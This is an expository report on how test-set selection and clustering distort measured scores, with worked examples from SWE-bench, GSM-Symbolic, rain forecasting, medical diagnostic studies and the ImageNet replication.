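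These methods estimate the variation between sources from the sources in the test, so they need a fair number of them. With three clusters, the estimate uses only three numbers. With one cluster, the clustered standard error is zero, because the overall score is that cluster's average and the deviations from it sum to zero. MacKinnon and colleagues say that no particular number of clusters is always enough. They also expect trouble when cluster sizes vary a lot, especially when a very few clusters are unusually large.

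The cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole clusters instead of single questions, has the same weakness. Qiu tried it on SWE-bench Verified with 40 tasks.

| Repositories × tasks | Cluster bootstrap interval contains the true score |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% of draws |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

When all 40 tasks come from one repository, resampling by repository returns the same 40 tasks every time, so the interval has zero width. This interval did worse than the ordinary one, which at least allows for chance differences between tasks.

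Corrections for a small number of clusters help somewhat. One replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of clusters, such as 2.26 for ten. Anglin simulated a text classifier tested on about 30 texts from each of 20 people. Intervals based on the effective number of texts contained the true value 93.0 percent of the time, and 94.7 percent when also corrected for the small number of people. In simulations of tests with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only a Bayesian method that gives each cluster its own accuracy worked at every size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same statistical model that the method assumes.

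Collecting more clusters is better still. Anglin considers 400 labelled texts, with a correlation of 0.1 between texts from the same person and a true performance of 90 percent. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 4.3 points if the texts come from 40 people (10 each), and plus or minus 9.3 points if they come from 8 people (50 each).

### Estimating the missing variance from other results

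When a test has too few sources to estimate the variation between them, the estimate has to come from other data. To test this approach, Qiu set aside 15 of the 100 original GSM-Symbolic questions as a pilot, estimated ρ from the model's results on their templates, and used ρ and the number of templates available to predict the spread of scores on the other 85. The predicted spread with ten templates was 3.49 times the spread with a hundred, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16 percent.

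The same estimate of ρ can be used to correct an interval after the test. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised its coverage to between 93 and 98 percent on the GSM-Symbolic tests with 50 or fewer templates. This correction failed for another common score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage for that score was only 76 percent with ten templates.

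For SWE-bench Verified, the pilot data already existed, because the results of earlier systems are public. Results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted the median increase in spread for the other 119 to within 3 percent, as long as the test used at least two repositories. Results from three systems predicted it nearly as well. After widening, the intervals contained the true score 94 to 95 percent of the time, even for tests drawn from one repository. A buyer could use the same method to widen the interval for a new system that has run on only a few repositories.

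The prediction holds for a typical system, but systems differ. Excluding the most extreme tenth, their values of ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value from other systems may be wrong for the one the buyer cares about. The pilot must also be separate from the test. Qiu first split GSM-Symbolic by template, but found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test data at another level of difficulty. Splitting by original question did not change the results for ordinary accuracy, but it lowered the coverage for the 16-attempt score.

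### When the formula fits for another reason

A high ρ means that some grouping explains the variation in marks, but it doesn't prove that shared sources cause it. Qiu demonstrates this with the MATH-500 problems, which have no source labels but can be divided into 35 groups by subject and difficulty level. When each simulated test used all the problems from 12 of these groups, the design-effect formula seemed to work well. With a ρ of 0.40, it predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised their coverage from 58 to 95 percent.

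But the problems within a group had no known common source. Some tests had more hard algebra than others. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every test, the ordinary interval contained the true score 99 percent of the time without any widening. Part of the repository effect on SWE-bench Verified similarly arises because some repositories have harder tasks. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the median ρ from 0.034 to 0.012.

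If the mix of difficulty varies between tests, an evaluator can set the mix in advance without adding sources. If a model really does get the variants of one template all right or all wrong, only more templates will make the score more precise. Qiu therefore recommends setting the mix of subjects and difficulty first, and then calculating ρ for the sources that still vary.

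## How the selection of test cases biases a score

If an evaluator fixes the mix of easy and hard questions, scores will agree well from one test set to the next. But if that mix differs from the mix in actual use, all of those scores will be wrong by about the same amount. Scoring a model on selected cases assumes that a case's chance of entering the test set does not depend on whether the model gets it right. When this assumption fails, a short formula gives the size of the error.

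### The bias of a score

The inclusion probability of a case is its chance of entering the test set. For case i in the population of use, call this probability πᵢ, and let xᵢ be 1 if the model gets the case right and 0 if it doesn't. The expected size of the test set is the sum of all the πᵢ, and the expected number of right answers is the sum of all the products πᵢxᵢ. In a large test set, the average score is very nearly the ratio of these sums. Dividing both by the size of the population turns them into averages:

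average score = average of πᵢxᵢ / average of πᵢ

The accuracy in use is the plain average of the xᵢ. Subtracting it leaves the bias:

bias = (average of πᵢxᵢ − average of πᵢ × average of xᵢ) / average of πᵢ

The expression in brackets is the covariance between inclusion and correctness, so

bias = covariance of π and x / average inclusion probability

The bias is positive if the cases that the model gets right were more likely to be included than those it gets wrong. It is zero if every case had the same chance of inclusion, or if the chances differed for reasons unrelated to the model's success. Doubling every inclusion probability doubles the size of the test set but leaves the bias unchanged, because the average probability and the covariance both double.

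Suppose 70 percent of the cases a model handles in use are easy, and it gets 92 percent of them right. The other 30 percent are hard, and it gets 52 percent of those right. Its accuracy in use is 80 percent (0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.52). Now suppose easy cases are twice as likely as hard ones to enter the test set, perhaps because experts agree on their answers more quickly.

| Cases | Share in use | Relative chance of inclusion | Share of the test | Accuracy |
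|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 2 | 82.4% | 92% |
| Hard | 30% | 1 | 17.6% | 52% |

The average score is now 84.9 percent. With 10,000 test items, a typical 95 percent interval runs from about 84.2 to 85.6 percent, well above the true accuracy of 80 percent. With 100 items drawn in the same biased way, the interval would be about 14 points wide and would contain the true accuracy roughly two times in three.

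The same selection affects different models differently. A second model that gets 85 percent of easy cases and 75 percent of hard ones right has an accuracy in use of 82 percent, which makes it the better of the two. But on the biased test it scores 83.2 percent, below the first model's 84.9. Comparing the models question by question doesn't correct this, because that removes chance differences and the selection bias is systematic.

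Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, measured how much a model's score depends on which test items are used. They studied two language tests then in common use: SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage of text, and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted each test's items by a feature such as difficulty or length, cut the sorted list into ten equal slices, and scored 125 existing models on the SQuAD slices and 10 on the MNLI slices. When items were sorted by difficulty, the standard deviation of a model's score across the ten slices was 12.5 points on SQuAD and 21.0 on MNLI. When they were sorted by how much the human labellers had disagreed, it was 6.6 and 7.7 points. Random slices of the same size gave only 1.2 and 1.0 points, and sorting by length gave only slightly more.

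In 7 of the 10 difficulty slices on each test, the models' ranking also differed from the usual one by more than chance would explain. Two of the best SQuAD models had the same overall score of 90, but one seemed to do better on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

These slices are far more lopsided than any test set someone would build in good faith. The difficulty measure was also based on how well another language model could predict the right answer, so it's not very surprising that similar models failed on the same items. The contrast with length is more useful because it shows that an evaluator can get the mix of lengths quite wrong with little effect on the score, since length had little to do with whether the models were right on these tests.

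### Why a very large test set doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the covariance formula to compare the quality of a sample with its size. Let Rᵢ be 1 if case i actually ended up in the sample and 0 otherwise, and let f be the share of the population in the sample. The exact error of the sample average is then the covariance of R and x divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

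error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of x, which for right-or-wrong marks is √(p(1 − p)), and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and being right, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is unrelated to the correlation within clusters, which is usually written with the same letter. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected.

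In a simple random sample from a population of N cases, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), which is minute when N is large. Other ways of collecting data offer no such guarantee. Setting the error equal to that of a random sample gives the effective sample size, the number of random cases that would be equally accurate:

effective size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election, where a large survey had underestimated the vote for Donald Trump. Comparing the survey with the result gave a correlation, ρ, of about −0.005. Even with a correlation that weak, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The usual interval computed from the 2.3 million answers would be centred about 76 standard errors from the true value. Meng concludes that when selection is biased, more data makes analysts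 more confident in a wrong answer.

The 10,000 items in the example with easy and hard cases are worth about 65 random ones, yet ρ is only about 0.012 if the population of use holds a million cases. ρ can't be large when the sample is a small share of the population, so a value that most people would dismiss as no correlation can still matter. Meng calculates that with 1 percent of the population in the sample and an average of one half, ρ can't exceed about 0.1 even under the worst possible selection. A verifier learns more from how much the chance of inclusion differed between kinds of cases than from the size of ρ.

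Improving the selection of test cases is therefore more effective than adding cases. Cutting ρ by a fifth raises the effective size by more than half. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a theoretical study of data that people leave on online platforms and in other social systems, likewise finds that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to correct for poor sampling.

Nobody can measure ρ from the test set alone, because every case in it has R = 1. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about surveys, where the calculation needs an outside benchmark such as an official count. For a model, the equivalent benchmark is its true accuracy in use, and a verifier who already knew that wouldn't need the test.

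*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the criticism of the large vaccination surveys, objects that the framework ignores survey errors other than sampling bias, and that the correlation can't be used to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Both points apply to test scores. The identity takes the marks as given, so it doesn't account for a wrong answer key. Meng acknowledges the same limit for false survey answers. And a test set with a constant bias might still show that a model is improving, unless the improvement is confined to cases that the test set underrepresents.

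### Selecting on inputs and selecting on outcomes

In the example with easy and hard cases, the test still measured the model's accuracy on each kind of case correctly. Only the mix was wrong, so anyone who knew the true mix could fix the score. This is typical of selection on inputs, where a case's chance of inclusion depends only on what the model sees before it answers. Machine-learning researchers call the result covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same.

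Selection on outcomes, where a case's chance of inclusion depends on the right answer, changes how often an outcome follows a given kind of input. For example, a weather model might estimate the chance of rain from a satellite image. For a certain kind of cloudy image, it rains 30 percent of the time, and a good model says 30 percent. If the evaluator keeps every case in which it rained and one in ten of the others, 100 such images become 30 rainy cases and 7 dry ones, so it rained in 81 percent of the cases that remain. The good model's estimate now looks far too low, and a model that says 81 percent looks perfect. If the evaluator had picked more of these cloudy images without looking at whether it rained, the figure would have stayed at 30 percent.

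In general, if a(y) is the chance of keeping a case with outcome y, the test set follows the relation

P_test(y given x) = a(y) × P(y given x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of a(y) for that input and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a depends only on x, it cancels, and the original relation returns.

Forecasters call this consequence the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and one third of that variance was predictable. The best possible forecast used all the predictable information. A deliberately poor "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to the best forecast every time.

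| Forecast | Average miss, all outcomes | Average miss, outcomes in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist wins among the top outcomes because most of an extreme outcome is unforeseeable bad luck. When the outcome was 2, the best forecast averaged 0.67, which was 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averaged 3.17, which was 1.17 too high. Lerch and colleagues see the same mistake in public life, where economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight, though hardly anyone checked how often they had predicted crises that never came.

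Forecasters who know that people will judge them only after disasters have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a false alarm doesn't hurt them because nobody evaluates it. The same paper says that sorting cases by outcome before scoring also introduces a bias, even when all the cases are kept. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead, for example by looking at everything that happened after the model predicted heavy rain. Another remedy is a score that covers every case but gives more weight to errors about extreme values.

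### One rain model on two test sets

Builders of rain-forecasting models regularly select data by outcome, filling their datasets with rainy periods because heavy rain is rare and matters most. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* by running one model on two test sets from the same months.

The model takes satellite images and produces 20 possible radar maps of rain over Germany for the next half hour. Metzl and colleagues trained it on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on two sets of sequences from May to October 2020. Each set had 122,644 sequences, and each sequence covered a 128-kilometre square. One set was a simple random sample. For the other, a sequence's chance of inclusion rose with rainfall during the forecast period, from 0.4 percent for a completely dry sequence to 100 percent.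 This sampling rule came from DGMR, an influential 2021 rain model.

They scored the forecasts in several ways. The frequency bias is the number of map points with forecast rain divided by the number with observed rain, so a value above 1 means the model forecasts rain too often. The critical success index is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms.

| Score | Random test set | Rain-rich test set | Rain-rich, reweighted |
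|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, light rain | 1.541 | 0.688 | 1.540 |
| Frequency bias, moderate rain | 0.747 | 0.245 | 0.735 |
| Frequency bias, strong rain | 0.687 | 0.233 | 0.667 |
| Critical success index, light rain | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.198 |

On the random set, the model forecast light rain about one and a half times as often as it occurred. On the rain-rich set, it seemed to forecast light rain too rarely, so a developer would have concluded that the model should forecast it more often. The 95 percent intervals for the ratio of forecasts to occurrences are far apart, at 1.41 to 1.71 on the random set and 0.67 to 0.72 on the rain-rich set. Metzl and colleagues computed them by resampling whole weeks, since neighbouring hours share the same weather.

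The critical success index nearly doubled at the same time, so the model looked more skilful as well as too dry. Both changes make sense because the rain-rich set left out nearly all the dry sequences, which can contain false alarms but no hits.

The last column of the table uses the rain-rich set but weights each sequence by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. This brought the light-rain figure back to 1.54. The weighting was possible because Metzl and colleagues had recorded every sequence's chance of inclusion and none was zero. SEVIR, a popular benchmark, doesn't meet these conditions, so its users can't undo the selection in this way.

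To check that the training data hadn't caused the reversal, they trained a second version of the model on randomly chosen sequences. Its frequency bias for light rain also reversed, from 1.38 to 0.59. A separate check used data from Italy, outside the training area and seven years after the training period. It found the same reversal in a related measure, the position of the observed value among the 20 forecasts.

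The wrong diagnosis would also have led to a worse model. Metzl and colleagues varied a setting called guidance. Raising it makes the output follow the satellite images more closely, and in this case it also produced more rain. On the rain-rich set, raising guidance from 1 to 4 moved the light-rain frequency bias from 0.69 to 0.94, close to the ideal of 1, and nearly every other score improved or held steady. On the random set, the same change raised the light-rain bias from 1.54 to 2.06 and the strong-rain bias from 0.69 to 6.47. The critical success index for light rain rose on both sets, so it would not have revealed the problem.

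Training on rain-rich data had some value. It gave the model a higher critical success index on both test sets than the other version had, though the model also overpredicted light rain more. Metzl and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off and object only to testing and tuning on such data. In theory, a perfect learner trained on rain-rich data would look well calibrated on a rain-rich test. The real model didn't, so the theory is more accurate about what training pushes a model toward than about how the model turns out.

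The experiment covers one type of model, one selection rule and one training run for each version. The size of the effect will differ elsewhere, but its direction follows mathematically from how the test cases are selected. The DGMR paper may show the same effect. Its model overpredicts in a chart reweighted to normal conditions and underpredicts in a chart from the paper's rain-rich test set, but the paper does not comment on the difference.

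### Sick and healthy patients in equal numbers

Medical researchers have studied selection on outcomes for decades, because a disease may be so rare that a random sample of patients contains hardly any cases. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Reporting only one of them would recreate the forecaster's dilemma, since a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100 percent.

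Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each, and the test set consists of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. The model flags 450 of the sick and 50 of the healthy, so 90 percent of its alarms are correct. In use, only 2 percent of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 18 of the 20 sick ones and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of these 116 alarms are correct, or about 16 percent, although the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. Its overall accuracy is also 90 percent in both settings, so the drop can't be seen from accuracy alone.

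*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) shows how the choice of patients biased a result in a published study of spinal abscesses. The study's researchers took 63 patients with an abscess and 126 others with back pain, and looked for a classic combination of three symptoms. Five patients with an abscess had the combination, as did one without. The study reported that 5 out of 6, or 83 percent, of patients with the combination have an abscess. But the researchers had chosen their patients so that a third had an abscess. If 1 percent of people with back pain had one, the same data would give about 9 percent instead of 83. The study's figures would also imply, absurdly, that 32 percent of emergency patients with back pain but without the combination have an abscess.

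A verifier can redo this calculation for the share of sick people in her own population if the sensitivity and specificity stay the same there. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports that AI systems tested on a set with extra cancer cases gave results statistically similar to those from complete screening data, once the proportions were adjusted to real cancer rates. The paper says that the data collection has to be stringent. Many test sets don't meet this condition.

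### Obvious cases

Sensitivity and specificity carry over from a test set to actual use only if the sick and healthy people in the test set each resemble their counterparts in use, and often they don't. Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who noticed that studies of medical tests included too narrow a range of patients. Most diseases come in degrees, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the borderline. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the general population, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

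Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the effect of case selection with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97 percent. In the general population they are 72 and 92 percent. If 10 percent of a family doctor's patients have such an infection, the doctor would expect 78 percent of positive results to be correct based on the study's figures, but only 50 percent based on the general population's. Adjusting for the share of patients who are infected corrects only part of the error.

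A real blood test for heart failure shows a smaller effect. It correctly ruled out heart failure in 76 percent of the 842 emergency patients who were short of breath for another reason, a specificity of 76 percent. Of these patients, 72 had a chronic heart condition and tended to have higher blood values. Kohn and colleagues calculate that without them, the specificity would have been about 82 percent. Leaving out unclear test results can also raise a score. Two studies of a bedside ultrasound for blood clots, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100 percent. A third study found a sensitivity of 70 percent after enrolling 183 patients in order of arrival and requiring the examiner to decide even when the image was ambiguous. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies had left out the ambiguous images.

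Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) looked for such effects across 487 studies of medical tests. They measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy volunteers had ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary patients, but this is weak evidence on its own because there were only five such studies and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37. Studies that didn't take patients consecutively had ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1), which is firmer evidence. Selection can also make a test look worse. When researchers chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, the ratio was half as high, perhaps because doctors don't refer people who are most obviously sick or healthy.

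The same designs are common for medical AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reports that researchers typically begin validating such systems on sick and healthy patients collected separately, because this is convenient. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that datasets assembled by vendors may contain more scans with obvious disease, or images taken under ideal conditions. A hospital that reads of a 97 percent sensitivity should therefore find out how ill the test patients were.

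### Cases without a confirmed answer

A case can enter a test set only if somebody has established the right answer. In medicine that may take an operation, and doctors don't operate on people who seem healthy. Verification bias arises if doctors use the model's answers to decide who gets the definitive examination, because those answers then determine which cases can enter the test set.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. A model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent checks all of them, and doctors biopsy everyone it flags and one in ten of the others.

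| | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| No cancer, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 47% |

Suppose a cancer-detection model is tested only on patients who had a biopsy, and every patient it flagged had one. The model seems to miss almost no cancers, because the patients it missed rarely had a biopsy and so are mostly left out of the test set. Its measured specificity is much too low, because most of the people it correctly cleared are left out too. The share of its alarms that are correct is accurate, because every flagged patient is included.

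Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children had had their appendix removed, and surgeons had hardly ever operated on a child without that pain. The pain had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 5 percent, which would make it worthless as a sign, but the study mostly measured how surgeons choose their patients.

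Verification bias can badly distort sensitivity and specificity while leaving the diagnostic odds ratio unchanged. In the cancer example, the ratio is 36 both for all patients and for those with a biopsy, because the rise in sensitivity and the fall in specificity cancel exactly. Rutjes and colleagues found no consistent effect of verification bias on the ratio, but this does not rule out bias in sensitivity and specificity.

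In most studies of AI systems for thyroid nodules, only nodules that surgeons removed have a confirmed diagnosis. The studies therefore leave out nodules that doctors only monitor, which are probably more often harmless. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* calls this the most frequent source of bias in the studies it reviews, and says the reported performance of AI models trained and tested on surgical patients is likely to be optimistic.

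Researchers can keep unconfirmed cases in a study by following those patients to see whether the disease appears, but follow-up is a weaker check than the definitive test. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow need an X-ray. Of the 311 adults who could, 58 had an X-ray anyway, and 2 of them (3.5 percent) had a fracture. The other 253 had only follow-up, which found problems in 3 (1.2 percent). If fractures were equally common in both groups, follow-up missed about six, and the study counted each as a correct all-clear.

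## What happened when researchers rebuilt a test set

Researchers can test how much a score depends on the choice of test cases by building a second test set with the same procedure and running the same models on it. If the procedure determines what kind of cases are included, the two scores should differ only by sampling error. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for two of the most widely used image recognition tests. Every model tested scored lower on the new pictures, by more than chance would explain, but the models that did best on the old tests were still at or near the top.

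### New pictures for two old tests

The two tests were CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues built a new set of 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original pictures came from. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the originals.

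For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues took photographs uploaded to the website Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Like the original team, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given object. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency, and a high value means people easily recognise the object. The researchers mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids to learn how selection frequencies were distributed in each class. They then drew ten new pictures per class with the same distribution and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

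| Test and model | Original score | New score | Drop | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

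Across all the models, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On the ImageNet score that allows five guesses per picture, the best model fell from 96 to 90 percent, a loss of about five years of progress.

The old scores predicted the new ones closely. On ImageNet, the new score was roughly 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.69 times the old score minus 72.7 points. Because both multipliers are greater than 1, models with higher old scores tended to lose fewer points.

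### Three possible causes of a drop

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between the two scores into three parts. Call all the pictures that the original recipe could have produced the old population, and all those that the repeated recipe could have produced the new population. Then

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on old population) + (accuracy on old population − accuracy on new population) + (accuracy on new population − new score)

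The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows if developers keep adjusting their models to do well on the same test pictures. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which appears if repeating the original collection procedure produces pictures that are easier or harder than the originals. The last bracket is the sampling error of the new test set.

Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval for a score extends at most about 1 point either way, and a 99.99 percent interval extends at most about 2.

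The results are evidence against overuse of the old test, although it is a more plausible explanation. Later models came out of more years of tuning on the same pictures, so overuse should have inflated their old scores the most, and their lead over early models should have shrunk on new pictures. Instead, the best ImageNet model's lead over AlexNet, a 2012 design, grew from 26.4 points on the old pictures to 28.2 on the new ones.

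Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. If overuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the leads would look the same. Ruling that out would take a second test set drawn at random from the same original pool and kept hidden for years, and they knew of none for either test. They suggest two reasons why overuse may have done little harm. Researchers may use a shared test in a restricted way, similar to the Ladder, an algorithm that protects competitions against overuse. Standard training methods may also produce models too similar for anyone to find one that fits the test pictures unusually well.

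That leaves the distribution gap as the main possible explanation. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr pool, using different selection rules, to see how much the choice of pictures could matter.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change from original score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 |
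| The ten most-picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets came from the same website and went through the same check for wrong labels. Yet the choice of selection rule changed the average score by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst networks developed since AlexNet. The formula for selection bias predicts an effect in this direction, since models are more often right about pictures that many workers pick. People may not find the new pictures any harder, since in a small experiment on CIFAR-10 they were about equally accurate on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the models.

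### How matching let harder pictures in

By the workers' choices, the matched set's pictures were slightly clearer than the originals (73 percent against 71), so models should have found them about as easy. The models' scores still dropped. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was a rough estimate of the true one, the share of all possible workers who would pick it. Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. Somebody tries to find coins in pile B that match pile A by flipping each one ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. The chosen coins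 have the same record over those ten flips as the coins in pile A, but over ten more flips they will land heads about half the time.

The same thing happens with pictures, though the effect is smaller. Suppose there are only two kinds: clear pictures, which 90 percent of workers would pick, and unclear ones, which 60 percent would pick. ImageNet's original team had already filtered its pictures, so suppose 80 percent of them are clear, against 20 percent in the Flickr pool. A clear picture has a 19 percent chance of being picked by exactly 8 out of 10 workers, and an unclear one has a 12 percent chance. Most pictures with this result in the original set are therefore clear, while 71 percent of those in the Flickr pool are unclear pictures that scored well by chance. The true selection frequency of pictures with this result averages 86 percent in the original set and 69 percent in the pool,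 but the matching procedure treats the two groups as equivalent.

More workers per picture would reduce the problem but not remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work through a simple mathematical version of the problem. With n workers per picture and their illustrative distributions, a share n/(n + 4) of the rebuilt set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. The intended share is 71 percent with 10 workers and 91 percent with 40.

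To test the explanation, they had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was now 85.2 percent for the original pictures and 80.7 percent for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt set was less clear after all. They also repeated the matching with the first study's own data, using fewer workers per picture. Going from ten to five widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was letting harder pictures into the rebuilt set.

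They then estimated how models would have scored if the new pictures had been as clear as the old ones. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40 workers' judgements cut the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Judgements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, so a smaller bias of the same kind remained. The jackknife, a standard correction that leaves out one worker at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

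Some of those 3.6 points may also come from how the sets were built. Workers differ in how readily they pick any picture, and the statistical model behind the correction does not account for this. The original pictures also had to satisfy two groups of workers several years apart, while the new ones had to satisfy only the later group. After the correction, the slope between old and new ImageNet scores was 1.01 (±0.09) instead of 1.13, so better models no longer seem to lose less accuracy on the new set. There is still no clear sign that they lose more, as overuse of the old test set would have caused.

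### Disputed labels in the new set

Another proposed explanation is that more of the new photographs show several objects. A model that answers "dog" for a picture labelled "sofa" gets no credit, even if the picture shows both. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) ran 315 models on both sets and found that scores were about 6 to 14 points lower on the new one. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points. They report that about 48 percent of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16 percent of the originals.

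However, those two percentages come from different relabelling projects, and the one for the original pictures may be much too low. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the original pictures and found several valid labels on 33.3 percent of them. An earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, put the shares at 30.0 percent for the originals and 34.4 percent for the new set. If those figures are closer to the truth, the two sets differ only a little in this respect, and part of the shrinkage comes from a more generous list of accepted answers for the new pictures.

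Some wrong labels also remained after the hand check. Guo looked at the new pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong, and an independent relabelling showed that 67 percent of them were mislabelled. The figure was 61 percent for the original ImageNet pictures that every classifier got wrong. Bad labels therefore lower scores on both tests, and it isn't clear how much they add to the difference between the scores.

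A new test set therefore has its own selection bias. Models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet set mainly because its pictures were harder, and neither set is the correct standard for judging the other. A verifier whose re-test gives a lower score should find out how the testers chose the new cases before concluding that the developer's figure was inflated. Noisy matching can cause the same mistake outside image tests, for example if a hospital used a single unreliable blood test to pick new patients who resembled an earlier group.

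### The same questions in other words

To change a language model test, researchers can reword its questions instead of collecting new material. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had a language model write five rewordings of each. The answer options and their order stayed the same. They tested 34 models on every wording, then assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one wording at random for each question.

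Most models did worse on the mixed versions than on the original wording. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, 28 models did worse, 5 scored about the same and 1 did better. On average, a model changed its answer to 15 to 30 percent of the questions at least once across the six wordings, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

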